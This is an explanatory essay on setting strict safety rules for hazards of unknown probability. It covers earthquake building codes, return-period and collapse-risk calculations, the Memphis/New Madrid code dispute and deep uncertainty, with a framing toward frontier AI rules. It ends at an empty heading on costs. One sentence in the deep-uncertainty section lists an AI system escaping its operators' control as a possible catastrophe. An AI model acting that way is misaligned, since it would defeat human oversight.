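# Strict safety rules against hazards of unknown probability and timing, from earthquake codes to frontier AI

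## What does it mean not to know a hazard's probability or timing?

Governments often make people pay for protection against disasters whose timing nobody can predict. Earthquake building codes are the clearest example. An engineer in San Francisco must design an apartment block to withstand shaking that may come next week or only after the owners have demolished it, and the extra steel costs the same either way. Rules for dams, flood defences and nuclear plants work in a similar way. Legislators have recently begun to write such rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

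A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an earthquake, regardless of how much damage it would do. People can be ignorant about a hazard in different ways. Seismologists can't predict when the next great earthquake will strike California, but they know roughly how often such earthquakes happen there. In the central United States, they disagree about the rate too. With frontier AI, nobody can yet list all the possible harms, let alone say how often each one happens. These differences matter because most arguments for a costly safety rule depend on knowing at least one of these things. An argument that relies on the earthquake rate may work in California but fail in the central United States.

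### Why nobody can date an earthquake

The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes, counts a statement as a prediction only if it gives the date and time, the place and the magnitude. The agency says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake by this definition, and that its own scientists do not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

Seismologists lack a reliable warning sign for earthquakes. People have proposed swarms of small tremors, radon in local water and restless animals, but most such signs appear without an earthquake following, and most earthquakes happen without any of them. The USGS describes a forecast made in China several decades ago, based on small tremors and odd animal behaviour. Many people slept outdoors and survived the earthquake that followed. The next large earthquake in China had no precursors, and thousands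 died.

Seismologists had their best chance to predict an earthquake at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Moderate earthquakes had struck there at fairly regular intervals, so in 1985 forecasters said another was due by 1993. Researchers then placed instruments along about 40 kilometres of the fault to record any warning signs. The earthquake, of magnitude 6.0, struck on 28 September 2004. It came without warning, according to The Daily Star's *Earthquake prediction is still far off* (2005), a news agency report on the results. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable, and urged their field to work instead on forecasting the strength and location of damaging shaking.

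Parkfield is one earthquake on one fault, so it cannot rule out precursors everywhere, but it is where researchers were best equipped to detect one. Even the looser 1985 forecast has a mixed record. *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network (CISN), gives it partial credit; the place and size were about right, but the date was eleven years out. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* is harsher, arguing that the forecast was so vague that an earthquake could quite easily have matched it by chance, and that the theory behind it, in which a stretch of fault keeps breaking in much the same way, has failed comprehensive tests.

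### From a date to a rate

Long-run rates are easier to estimate, because scientists can use records of past earthquakes and maps of faults. USGS's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015) estimates that earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7, the size of the destructive 1994 Northridge earthquake, occur about once every 6.3 years across the state.

Engineers call such a figure a return period: the average time between events of at least a given size. If the return period is T years, the chance of the event in any one year is about 1/T, and the chance of a year without it is 1 − 1/T. Suppose that each year is independent of the one before. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − 1/T)^n, and the chance of at least one event in those n years is the remainder:

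P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

If a building has a working life of 50 years and the return period T is 475 years, the chance of no event during that life is (474/475)^50, or about 0.90, which leaves about a 10% chance of at least one. With T = 2,475, the chance of no event is about 0.98, which leaves about 2%. Code writers use both return periods as design levels, and engineers often quote them as "10% in 50 years" and "2% in 50 years".

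The phrase "475-year earthquake" misleads people who take it to mean that one comes every 475 years. The formula gives a town a 63% chance of at least one such earthquake in 475 years, and so a 37% chance of none. It also gives a town hit last year the same chance of being hit this year as it had before.

On that last point, the formula does not match the geology, because stress builds up on a fault while it stays locked. In September 2026, USGS raised its estimate of the 30-year chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area from 72% to 74.1%. *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (White, 2026) explained that the estimate rose because more time had passed without a major earthquake. USGS did the calculation at the request of the San Francisco Chronicle, according to The Inertia. The constant-rate formula is a convenient way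 to set standards, and a good one where nobody knows how far a fault is through its cycle.

Estimates of a "known" rate also change as the science does. For the same Bay Area event, USGS and other scientists gave a 70% chance before 2030 in *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999), then 62% before 2032 in *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003), then 72% before 2043 in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016). Converted with the formula, these estimates correspond to return periods between about 23 and 32 years. A difference of that size would hardly affect anyone's decision whether to reinforce a school.

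Estimates are less reliable for rarer events. Between the 2008 and 2015 forecasts, the 30-year chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in California rose from about 4.7% to 7.0%, or from roughly one every 620 years to one every 410, because the new model allowed a rupture to spread across several faults at once. Modest revisions can also have large consequences. Jaiswal, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the U.S. Geological Survey's earthquake shaking hazard forecasts*, compared how many people live where successive national models give at least a 2% chance of very strong shaking in 50 years. The number was 111.8 million under the 2018 model and 159.2 million under the 2023 model.

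### Expected loss

Regulators can use a hazard's rate to calculate expected loss, which is the probability of each event times the loss it would cause, added up over all the events. Suppose the 475-year shaking would destroy a building worth $10 million. The expected loss is $10 million divided by 475, or about $21,000 a year. Strengthening the building is worth the money if it prevents all of that loss and costs the equivalent of $10,000 a year.

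Now suppose that the true return period is 2,475 years. The expected loss drops to about $4,000 a year, and the same strengthening wastes money. The case for the rule therefore depends on the rate, and when experts dispute the rate, the answer varies with the estimate chosen.

The probability and timing of large earthquakes in the central United States are uncertain. A series of them struck near New Madrid, Missouri, upriver from present-day Memphis, in the winter of 1811–12, before there were instruments to record them. Seismologists know of far too few large earthquakes there to estimate a rate by counting them, as they can for moderate earthquakes in California, and they have argued for decades about what to infer from those few.

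Expected loss doesn't show how severe a loss could be, even when its probability is well established. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $100,000, but a city could absorb the smaller loss and might never recover from the larger.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) gave economists terms for the difference between California and Memphis. He used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer that covers thousands of similar houses faces risk, because it can predict about how many will burn, though not which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for all other cases, where the situation is so nearly unique that nobody can form a group of similar instances to count.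 Under what later writers call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them well-founded probabilities.

Knight thought the two "categorically different", but conceded that a person facing a single decision will usually express an opinion as odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. Some theorists concluded that the distinction was unnecessary. They argued that anyone willing to bet on an event reveals a degree of belief in it, and that an observer can infer a probability from the bets if they are consistent enough. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage worked out the consistency conditions this requires.

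Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) illustrates an unknown probability with two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 of each. A player who bets on a colour and draws it wins $100. Within either urn, most people do not care which colour they bet on. But when asked to choose between the urns, most prefer Urn II, whether the bet is on red or on black.

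No set of probabilities is consistent with these choices. If the first choice means that red is more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, then black must be less likely in Urn II, because the probabilities of red and black in each urn add up to one. The second choice implies the opposite. A minority prefer the unknown urn both times, and their choices are inconsistent in the same way.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, drawn from colleagues' and seminar audiences' answers to a hypothetical experiment, though a nearly identical laboratory test by the economist John Chipman pointed the same way. Savage was among those Ellsberg tested who broke the axioms and stood by their choices. Ellsberg described the usual pattern as a kind of conservatism, in which people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. Whether people should choose this way is disputed,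 and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa concluded that they need more practice in following the axioms. The dispute matters to regulators because citizens who dislike unknown odds may want more protection in Memphis than the best estimate of expected loss would support, and it is not obvious that a regulator should overrule them.

The player in Ellsberg's problem knows that both urns contain only red and black balls. Policymakers often know less. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) defined deep uncertainty as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that describes the problem, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough, so a dispute purely about values would meet the definition.

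Lempert and colleagues accept averaging experts' best guesses for short-term problems where those guesses have some solid basis. For longer horizons, they object that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. They also expect each party to a dispute to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted, so that people end up arguing about the probabilities instead of the policy. They propose robust decision-making, which tests policies across many plausible futures rather than a single forecast.

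Another reason frontier AI falls under deep uncertainty is that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Engineers know what shaking does to masonry because they can study centuries of earthquake damage. With AI, people can name some of the possible catastrophes, such as help with a biological weapon or a system that escapes its operators' control, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely these are. But each new generation of models brings abilities that nobody has seen in use, and estimates for the named harms leave out the unnamed ones. *Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, uses AI's long-term effect on society as a standard example of a problem in which even the range of outcomes may be unknown. Knight also recognized this category, which he described as events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error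 of judgment.

### What makes a rule strict

A safety rule is strict when it binds people before any harm has occurred, places a substantial burden on them, and does not let them avoid it by arguing that the event is unlikely in their own case. A building code is strict in this sense if an inspector can keep a building empty until it complies. A leaflet advising householders to strap down their water heaters is a safety measure, but not a strict one. Some strict rules are also stricter than others. At the same site, a code written around the 2,475-year shaking requires more strength than one written around the 475-year shaking.

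How strict a rule is and what it regulates are separate choices. A performance standard sets the required result, such as a building staying upright under a stated level of shaking, and lets the engineer choose how to achieve it. A process standard sets the required steps, such as testing a product before release or reporting accidents to a regulator. Many regimes combine the two. A building department may set a performance target for the finished structure and also require a plan review and on-site inspections.

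A performance standard depends on someone being able to check the result. Structural engineers can calculate how a building's frame will respond to a given ground motion, and can inspect it after the next earthquake. When the list of possible harms is incomplete, a regulator cannot fully specify the required result and will tend to prescribe steps instead. But a developer can carry out every required test and still release a dangerous model if nobody thought to test for the danger.

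## How do building codes set a standard for earthquakes no one can predict?

An engineer sizing a column needs to know how much shaking it must withstand. American code writers set that figure without predicting any earthquake. They estimate how often each level of shaking occurs at a site, then choose a level to design for. Seismologists can make the estimates, but choosing the level is a judgment about safety and money, and code writers have changed their choice twice since the 1970s.

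USGS does the calculations and draws the maps. It follows rules written by the Building Seismic Safety Council, a body of engineers, builders and officials within the National Institute of Building Sciences, which works under contract to the federal government. Every few years the council publishes recommended provisions. The American Society of Civil Engineers adapts them for its design standard, ASCE 7. The International Building Code, an American model text, refers to that standard but has no legal force until a state or city adopts it.

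### From faults to a map

Seismologists call the method probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, and the Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) sets out its steps. Analysts first list the faults and wider zones that could produce an earthquake near the site. For each, they estimate how often earthquakes of each magnitude happen, using past earthquakes, the size of the fault and how fast strain builds up around it.

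They then estimate how hard each of those earthquakes would shake the site, using ground-motion models. These are equations, fitted mostly to past recordings, that relate shaking to magnitude, distance, type of fault and soil. The equations give a wide range of possible values. In earthquakes of about magnitude 7, instruments 10 kilometres from the fault have recorded peak accelerations from 0.15 g to 1.0 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. USGS runs several models and weights each by how well it is likely to suit the region.

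The last step is a sum over all the possible earthquakes:

yearly frequency of shaking above level a = sum of (yearly rate of each earthquake × chance that it shakes the site harder than a)

Suppose a site has two faults nearby. The first breaks every 250 years on average, and each time there is a 10% chance that the shaking at the site exceeds 0.6 g. It therefore causes shaking that strong at an average rate of 0.10/250, or 0.0004 times a year. The second breaks only every 5,000 years on average but has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.6 g, which adds 0.0001. The total is 0.0005 times a year, so shaking above 0.6 g has a return period of 2,000 years. Repeating the calculation for many levels of shaking gives the site's hazard curve, which an engineer can use to find the level of shaking with a return period of 475 years, or any other.

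The sum requires an earthquake rate for every fault. Where scientists disagree about a rate, analysts weight each estimate and combine them, so the finished map shows a single value for Memphis, as it does for San Francisco.

Tall buildings sway more slowly than short ones, so the same ground motion affects them differently. The maps therefore give one acceleration for a simple structure that takes 0.2 seconds to sway back and forth, about as long as a two-storey building takes, and another for a structure that takes one second, about as long as a ten-storey building takes. The engineer adjusts the values for the soil at the site and designs for two-thirds of the result.

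That design shaking and the building's use determine which of six categories the building falls into. In category A, where significant earthquake damage is unlikely, the engineer only has to meet general rules about holding the structure together. Category F covers hospitals, fire stations and other essential buildings within a few kilometres of a major fault. The code requires these buildings to be very strong and stiff, prohibits many types of structure with a bad record in earthquakes, and also regulates ceilings, pipes and electrical equipment. An engineer can follow all these rules without calculating the chance that the building will collapse. Researchers have made that calculation for typical designs, and code writers rely on their results.

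### From 475 years to 2,475

The 1971 San Fernando earthquake, near Los Angeles, damaged many modern buildings that met the codes of the time. Engineers then drafted a new approach in the 1970s and set the first target as shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once every 475 years on average. They based this level largely on how often large earthquakes were thought to strike the western states.

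The 475-year level suited the West better than the rest of the country. In California, where large earthquakes are fairly frequent, shaking at that level is unusually strong even for a large earthquake. Around New Madrid, scientists in the 1990s thought that a return period of more than 2,000 years was needed to capture the shaking from a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes. In 1988 a magnitude 6.8 earthquake on a known fault in Armenia had brought down hundreds of buildings and killed an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people. The committee revising the rules wanted to prevent a similar disaster in an American city that rarely has earthquakes.

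Western engineers objected that 2,000-year shaking in California was too strong to be a reasonable or economically justifiable basis for design. The committee also considered a single national return period essential for fairness and practicality. Its compromise, published in 1997, mapped the 2,475-year shaking, capped the values near the most active faults, and required engineers to design for only two-thirds of the mapped shaking. The two-thirds factor was based on a belief that buildings designed under the existing code could withstand about 1.5 times their design shaking with little risk of collapse. The factor also kept design values in much of coastal California close to their previous levels.

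The effect of the change varied from place to place. *Alternate Procedure for Development of Risk-Targeted Seismic Hazard* (Kehoe and Freeman, 2020) lists peak ground accelerations for nine American cities. The 2,475-year value is 1.69 times the 475-year value in San Francisco and 4.79 times in Charleston, South Carolina. Two-thirds of the 2,475-year value is therefore only 13% above the 475-year value in San Francisco, but more than three times it in Charleston. The actual increase in Charleston was probably smaller, because the older maps had already raised some values outside California.

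Some southeastern cities refused to adopt the new maps. They objected that the maps showed shaking comparable to California's where people believed the risk was much lower, in effect forcing local builders to make their buildings safer than Californian ones.

### A 1% chance of collapse

*Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) includes a calculation that partly supported the southeastern cities. Two buildings designed for the same 2,475-year shaking can have different chances of collapse. Nobody knows exactly how much shaking a given building can take, because that depends on the details of the ground motion and on the quality of the materials and workmanship. Some buildings will fall in shaking weaker than the mapped level, and weaker shaking is much more common in some places than in others. Kehoe and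 Freeman's hazard curves for San Francisco and Charleston nearly meet at a return period of 2,000 years, but a peak acceleration of 0.3 g comes about every 250 years in San Francisco and every 800 in Charleston.

To find the chance of collapse, an analyst needs the hazard curve and also a fragility curve, which gives the probability that the building collapses at each level of shaking. Luco and colleagues combine them as follows:

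P(collapse in a year) = ∫ H(c) f(c) dc

Here c is the building's capacity, the strongest shaking it can survive. H(c) is the yearly probability of shaking stronger than c, taken from the hazard curve. f(c) is the relative likelihood that the building's capacity is c, given by the slope of the fragility curve. The integral adds up the yearly probability of shaking that exceeds each possible capacity, weighted by how likely that capacity is.

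Suppose a building has a 10% chance of collapse in the 2,475-year shaking, about what simulations suggest for typical well-designed structures. Suppose also that its fragility curve is lognormal, so the logarithm of its capacity follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation (the "spread") of 0.6, and that the hazard curve is a power law with exponent 2, so shaking twice as strong comes a quarter as often. Kehoe and Freeman's figures give Portland, Oregon, a hazard curve about this steep between 475 and 2,475 years.

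Measure capacity in multiples of the mapped shaking. On a bell curve the lowest tenth lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the median capacity is e^(1.28 × 0.6), or about 2.16. The hazard curve is H(c) = (1/2,475) × c^(−2). For a lognormal capacity, the average of c^(−2) is:

2.16^(−2) × e^(2² × 0.6² / 2) ≈ 0.215 × 2.05 ≈ 0.44

The yearly chance of collapse is therefore 0.44/2,475, or about 0.00018. Over 50 years, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00018)^50, or about 0.9%.

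The overall chance of collapse is higher than the 0.2% found by multiplying the 2% chance of the mapped shaking by the 10% chance that such shaking causes collapse. That calculation leaves out collapses in weaker shaking and the greater chance of collapse in stronger shaking. In this example, about half of the risk comes from the weakest 12% or so of possible buildings, which would collapse at or below roughly the mapped level.

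The 50-year risk depends more on the assumed chance of collapse at the mapped shaking than on the assumed spread. Luco and colleagues used 0.8 as their best estimate of the spread and found that values from 0.6 to 1.0 made little difference to the maps. In the example, a spread of 0.8 gives a 50-year risk of 0.93% instead of 0.89%. If the chance of collapse at the mapped shaking is 20% instead of 10%, the risk rises to about 1.5%.

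Luco and colleagues calculated the 50-year chance of collapse for a site in the San Francisco Bay Area and one near Memphis. The mapped shaking at the 2,475-year level was similar, at 1.38 g and 1.29 g, but the chance of collapse was 1.1% in the Bay Area and 0.7% near Memphis. They then adjusted the mapped values until both sites had a 1% chance. This raised the Bay Area value slightly, to 1.44 g, and lowered the Memphis value by about a fifth, to 1.04 g.

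They chose 1% because it was a round number and roughly the average that the existing maps already gave in the western states, excluding the capped areas. The figure was therefore based on what western engineers were used to, rather than on what people would pay to avoid a collapse or the risk targets that regulators use in other industries.

The new maps went into ASCE 7 in 2010 and the International Building Code in 2012. NEHRP's *New “Risk-Targeted” Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* (2012), from the federal earthquake programme that sponsors the provisions, reports that design forces fell by as much as 30% around New Madrid and along the coasts of South Carolina and Oregon. In most other places they changed by less than 15%, but around Sacramento they rose by about 20%. Newer USGS hazard data account for a small part of these differences. The argument over whether Memphis should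 build to a strict code at all continued despite the lower values.

### The caps near active faults

The 1% target does not apply in parts of California near the San Andreas fault system, where the caps from the 1997 compromise still limit the mapped values.

The reason for the caps lies in how a site near a busy fault can get very rare shaking. If the fault breaks every 250 years, it will break about ten times in 2,500 years, and the 2,500-year shaking is roughly the strongest of those ten. The council's report gives the approximate relation:

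percentile of the shaking = 1 − (return period of the earthquake / return period of the shaking)

These numbers give the 90th percentile, which is shaking stronger than 90% of such earthquakes would produce at the site. Because the ground-motion models allow a wide range, the 90th percentile can be far above what engineers have traditionally designed for. Members of the 1997 committee thought it unreasonable to require that much. They also suspected that the range was too wide because the models of the day included few variables, not because the ground could really shake that hard. Where the calculated values were very large, the committee therefore limited them to the 84th percentile of the shaking expected from a large earthquake on a nearby fault.

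In the maps that Luco and colleagues studied, the cap lowered the shaking value in some places to only 0.4 times the 2,475-year value. USGS later calculated that, under its 2014 maps, the chance of collapse in 50 years was 1% outside the capped areas and as high as 9.45% inside them.

Defenders of the caps can measure safety by how well a building is protected in a single large earthquake. If a fault near a capped site produces the earthquake that engineers expect from it, there is a 16% chance that the shaking will exceed the mapped level. In Memphis, a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes would have about a 30% chance of exceeding the 2,475-year level for low buildings. By this measure, the Californian building is better protected. But it will face such earthquakes more often, so its occupants are at greater risk over the life of the building. The 1% target is based on lifetime risk, and it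 is hard to see why that should be the right measure everywhere except beside the San Andreas fault.

In 2014 the caps also lost their scientific basis, which was the idea that each fault has a "characteristic" earthquake, a typical largest event. The new model for California, which included multi-fault ruptures, dropped that idea. USGS could no longer calculate the caps under the old rules, so the council set up a committee, Project 17, which considered removing them.

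One proposal was to accept slightly more risk everywhere. If the maps used shaking with a return period of about 1,250 years, buildings across the country would have a roughly uniform 1.5% chance of collapse in 50 years, and California would need no caps. The committee rejected this because in a few eastern cities, such as Charleston and New York, the earthquake that contributes most to the hazard would have about an even chance of producing stronger shaking than the maps specified for low buildings.

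The other proposal was to keep 1% for most of the country and raise the figure gradually towards the active faults. Its supporters argued that without agreement among seismologists on the size of the characteristic earthquakes, engineers were choosing a size arbitrarily and accepting more risk by doing so. They said it would be better to choose the risk openly. The committee was not willing to specify a higher risk near faults and preferred to continue leaving the risk there as "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process".

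The committee's reluctance is understandable, because a code that openly allowed a 9% chance of collapse would be hard to defend to the people living in the buildings. But the risk is the same whether or not the code states it. A decision about how much safety Californians should pay for had become part of a technical rule about percentiles and magnitudes, where few people outside the profession would recognize it. The experts also disagreed about it. At a workshop in 2017, 32 participants voted to remove the caps, 14 voted to keep them, and 16 did not vote. The committee's own decision was not unanimous either.

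### The newest provisions

The council's 2020 provisions kept both the 1% target and the caps. USGS now replaces the characteristic earthquakes with those that contribute to the hazard at each site in its own calculations, and caps the shaking at the 84th percentile for the strongest of them. The committee found the results mostly similar to the old ones. *Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) described both rejected proposals, and the council published them alongside the provisions for future committees to consider. The 2020 edition also improved the maps in ways unrelated to the target. According to ENR's *Earthquake Engineering*, it replaced the two sway periods with many and included the effect of deep sedimentary basins under cities such as Los Angeles and Seattle.

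A change of this kind takes years to reach a building site. The 2020 provisions fed into the 2022 edition of ASCE 7 and then the 2024 International Building Code. On the Building Seismic Safety Council's (2021) timeline, they apply to construction in California from January 2026 to December 2031.

The next edition of the provisions is due in 2026. The Building Seismic Safety Council asked one of its drafting teams to revise the caps and consider alternatives that would set a specified collapse risk across the country, which reopens the question that Project 17 had closed. AWC's *Shaping Seismic and Wind Design Criteria*, from a trade association for wood products, describes work on the edition as winding down. According to EERI's *2026 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, a notice for a meeting of earthquake engineers, the American Society of Civil Engineers is expected to adopt the edition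 in its 2028 standard, and the International Building Code in 2030. For now the 1% target stands. *Development of liquefaction-targeted design basis in U.S. seismic provisions* (Makdisi, Kramer and colleagues, July 2026) still describes the risk-targeted maps as the current basis for design, and proposes a similar target for liquefaction, in which wet, sandy ground turns to liquid when shaken.

### Twelve dollars saved for each dollar spent

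None of these targets came from comparing costs with benefits, but the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) later estimated that the earthquake requirements in the 2018 model codes save $12 for every $1 they cost.

On the West Coast, an average building that meets the 2018 codes is about 1.5 times as strong and stiff as one designed under the 1988 code. Compared with building to the codes of around 1990, the extra strength adds about $600 million to the cost of one year's new buildings across the country and saves about $7 billion over the long term.

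| What the extra strength saves | Billions of 2018 dollars |
|---|---|
| Damage to property | 3.0 |
| Temporary living costs and direct interruption to business | 2.0 |
| Deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress | 1.0 |
| Indirect interruption to business | 1.0 |
| Urban search and rescue | 0.02 |

Although the main purpose of the code is to save lives, preventing deaths and injuries accounts for only a seventh of the benefit. Without it the ratio of benefits to costs would still be about 10 to 1, so the benefits exceed the costs whatever value the analysts put on a life. The ratio also varies with the assumed earthquake rates, because the savings are calculated as expected losses avoided. If strong shaking were half as frequent as the analysts assumed, the ratio would fall to about 6 to 1. The assumed rates would have to be about twelve times too high before the national costs exceeded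 the benefits.

That margin is a national average. The ratio is highest where earthquakes are most frequent, reaching 32 to 1 in some places. In much of the country, buildings must already resist wind forces greater than the earthquake forces, and the institute did not map a ratio there. California raises the average, so a city council in Missouri cannot use it to judge whether the code is worth its cost locally.

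The 12 to 1 figure also measures the return on a step builders have already taken, and further strengthening may return less. The institute estimated the return on exceeding the 2015 codes and found that stricter design would not pay for itself in about 2,700 counties but would in about 400. Building to the most cost-effective level in those 400 counties would save $4.3 billion for $1.2 billion spent, or about $4 for each $1. About 40 million people live in counties where it would pay to make new buildings twice as strong and stiff as the code requires. By this measure, the code is too lenient in the places with the most earthquakes.

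The institute has an interest in the result, since the council that writes the earthquake provisions belongs to it. Three federal agencies and four private sponsors paid for the study. But even if the true benefit were a third of the estimate, the requirements would save four times their cost nationally.

### Enforcement

All these calculations assume that builders follow the code. On 6 February 2023, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck southern Turkey about nine hours apart, killing more than 50,000 people there and thousands more in Syria. Turkey had strict rules. It had rewritten its earthquake code in 2007 and again in 2018, and the latest version uses both the 475-year and the 2,475-year shaking.

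Many of the buildings that collapsed were older than these rules, but some were newer. One of the best known was a twelve-storey block of luxury flats in Antakya, only about ten years old. For years, developers had in practice been able to choose the private firms that inspected their work. Governments had also repeatedly pardoned illegal construction. Under a 2018 amnesty, owners could legalize a building that broke the rules by registering it and paying a fee. No engineer had to check the building first, and the law made the owner responsible for its earthquake resistance.

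Poor enforcement does not explain every collapse. In parts of Antakya, instruments recorded shaking stronger than the 2,475-year level in the Turkish code, so even a building that fully met the code might have failed.

The worked example above gives a rough idea of how much bad construction matters. If weak concrete and missing steel halve a building's capacity, its chance of collapse in 50 years rises from 0.9% to about 3.5%, because shaking half as strong occurs four times as often on that hazard curve. Cutting the design shaking by 30%, the largest reduction the 1% target made anywhere on the maps, would raise the chance of collapse only to about 1.8%.

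## Was a strict code justified in Memphis, where large earthquakes are too rare to count?

Memphis, Tennessee, is near the New Madrid seismic zone, the source of the 1811–12 earthquakes. The International Building Code of 2000 would have required engineers there to design new buildings for shaking about as strong as in parts of California. Some local engineers and builders objected, and the argument went on for more than a decade. A strict code is harder to justify in Memphis than in San Francisco, because large earthquakes near Memphis are too rare for anyone to settle the argument by counting them.

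### Three dates

The 1811–12 earthquakes knocked down log cabins in the small town of New Madrid and did minor damage as far away as St. Louis, Louisville and Nashville. Seismologists infer the magnitudes from written accounts, and their estimates have ranged from just over 7 to about 8.

Geologists have found deposits left by older shaking that point to large earthquakes around 1450 and 900, though each date could be off by a century or more. Atkinson (2014), in *Quake Control*, reports that each of the three episodes included at least three large earthquakes, though local officials count each episode as one event. Three events leave only two gaps, of roughly 550 and 360 years. Seismologists usually round the return period to 500 years.

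Memphis's own history is little help in judging the hazard. Tomasello (2010), in *Building Code Seismic Safety Provisions*, pointed out that no building in the county had ever collapsed in an earthquake. But the city dates from 1819, after the last great earthquakes. If the return period is 500 years, the chance of no others in the 191 years to 2010 is about 68%, so a quiet history is likely even if the hazard is real.

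### From 10% to 0.01%

In 2003 the Northwestern University seismologist Seth Stein, the Memphis engineer Joseph Tomasello and Andrew Newman of Los Alamos National Laboratory argued against the new code. They showed how much the estimated chance of a large earthquake in the next 50 years depends on the model used.

USGS assumed a constant rate, which gives a chance of 50/500, or about 10%, over 50 years. For Californian faults, seismologists more often use models in which the chance is low just after an earthquake and grows as stress builds. Stein and his co-authors applied such models to New Madrid, assuming that the gaps between earthquakes average 500 years with a standard deviation of 100. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 0.1% of them are shorter than 191 years, the time that had passed by 2003, and about 0.5% are shorter than 241 years. The difference, about 0.4%, is the chance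 of an earthquake in the 50 years after 2003. If the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve instead, very short gaps are rarer and the chance is about 0.01%.

The highest estimate is therefore a thousand times the lowest, and all of them use the same three dates. The low estimates also depend on the assumed standard deviation, which nobody can establish from two gaps. A standard deviation of 200 years instead of 100 would raise the bell-curve estimate from 0.4% to about 4%.

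More data might not help much. At Pallett Creek, on the San Andreas fault, geologists have evidence of ten earthquake cycles. In 1989, different subsets of that evidence gave chances from 7% to 51% for a major earthquake within 30 years. Stein and his co-authors advised against relying on any specific number for New Madrid and preferred to call the chance "low", meaning under 10%.

According to Scientific American's *Is Money Wasted Preparing for a Major Midwest Quake?*, satellite positioning surveys by Stein's team found no sign that the ground was warping as it would before a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes. Stein later concluded that another such earthquake would never come and that building to Californian codes in the Midwest was "a colossal waste of money".

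Other seismologists disagreed. Susan Hough of USGS told Mother Jones (2011) that New Madrid had produced large earthquakes at least three times, and that a couple of centuries of written history was too short to judge by. Hough compared New Madrid with Japan, where a magnitude 9 earthquake had just struck. Chris Cramer of the University of Memphis drew the opposite conclusion from Stein about the ground measurements and thought they showed that the fault was reloading, according to a television report reposted in *Proposed earthquake building codes get researchers, commissioners shaking* (Handler, 2015).

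These experts disagreed about the model itself, which makes Memphis a case of deep uncertainty. Averaging their estimates doesn't resolve the dispute, because the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the constant-rate model gets, which is what they disagreed about. Giving equal weight to 10% and 0.01%, for example, produces about 5%, half of the larger number.

### Fifty years or 2,500

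Arthur Frankel, who had led the work on the USGS hazard maps, objected in *Comment on "Should Memphis build for California's earthquakes?"* (2003). Stein and his co-authors answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Should Memphis build for California's earthquakes?'"* (2003). The following year Frankel defended the comparison with California in a separate paper. *Comment on "How can seismic hazard around the New Madrid seismic zone..."* quotes that paper's conclusion that peak accelerations around New Madrid can exceed San Francisco's at yearly probabilities below 1 in 500. At those probabilities, the rapid shaking that most affects low buildings is similar in the two places.

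The threshold is 1 in 500 because the large earthquakes come roughly once every 500 years. A typical century around New Madrid has none, but about five occur in 2,475 years, the return period behind the code's maps. Midwestern rock also carries shaking more efficiently than California's, so each of these earthquakes causes stronger shaking at a given distance.

Stein and his co-authors accepted much of this. They estimated that earthquakes of a given magnitude were 30 to 100 times rarer around New Madrid than in southern California, but thought each one shook the ground about as hard as a Californian earthquake one magnitude larger. They agreed that a building that stood for 2,500 years might face comparable risks in the two places, but objected that real buildings last about 50 years. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimates that earthquake losses average $388 a year per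 million dollars' worth of buildings in Memphis, compared with $2,300 in Los Angeles and $3,168 in San Francisco.

They were therefore arguing partly about which return period to design for, a question seismology cannot settle. Stein and his co-authors suggested designing for the 500-year shaking, the same return period planners use for floods and other disasters. Luco and colleagues later found a lower lifetime chance of collapse near Memphis, which gave Stein's group some support. But correcting for it cut the design value there by only about a fifth, and the calculation assumed that the USGS earthquake rates were correct.

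The opponents also thought the maps overstated how strong the shaking would be. In St. Louis, people in 1811 reported rattling windows, fallen chimneys and a few "split" stone houses, which suggests weaker shaking than the USGS maps implied. Stein and his co-authors compared alternative maps, and the one that best matched these reports showed about 40% of the official value for St. Louis. They expected such uncertainties to last until the next major New Madrid earthquake.

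### How much the code would cost

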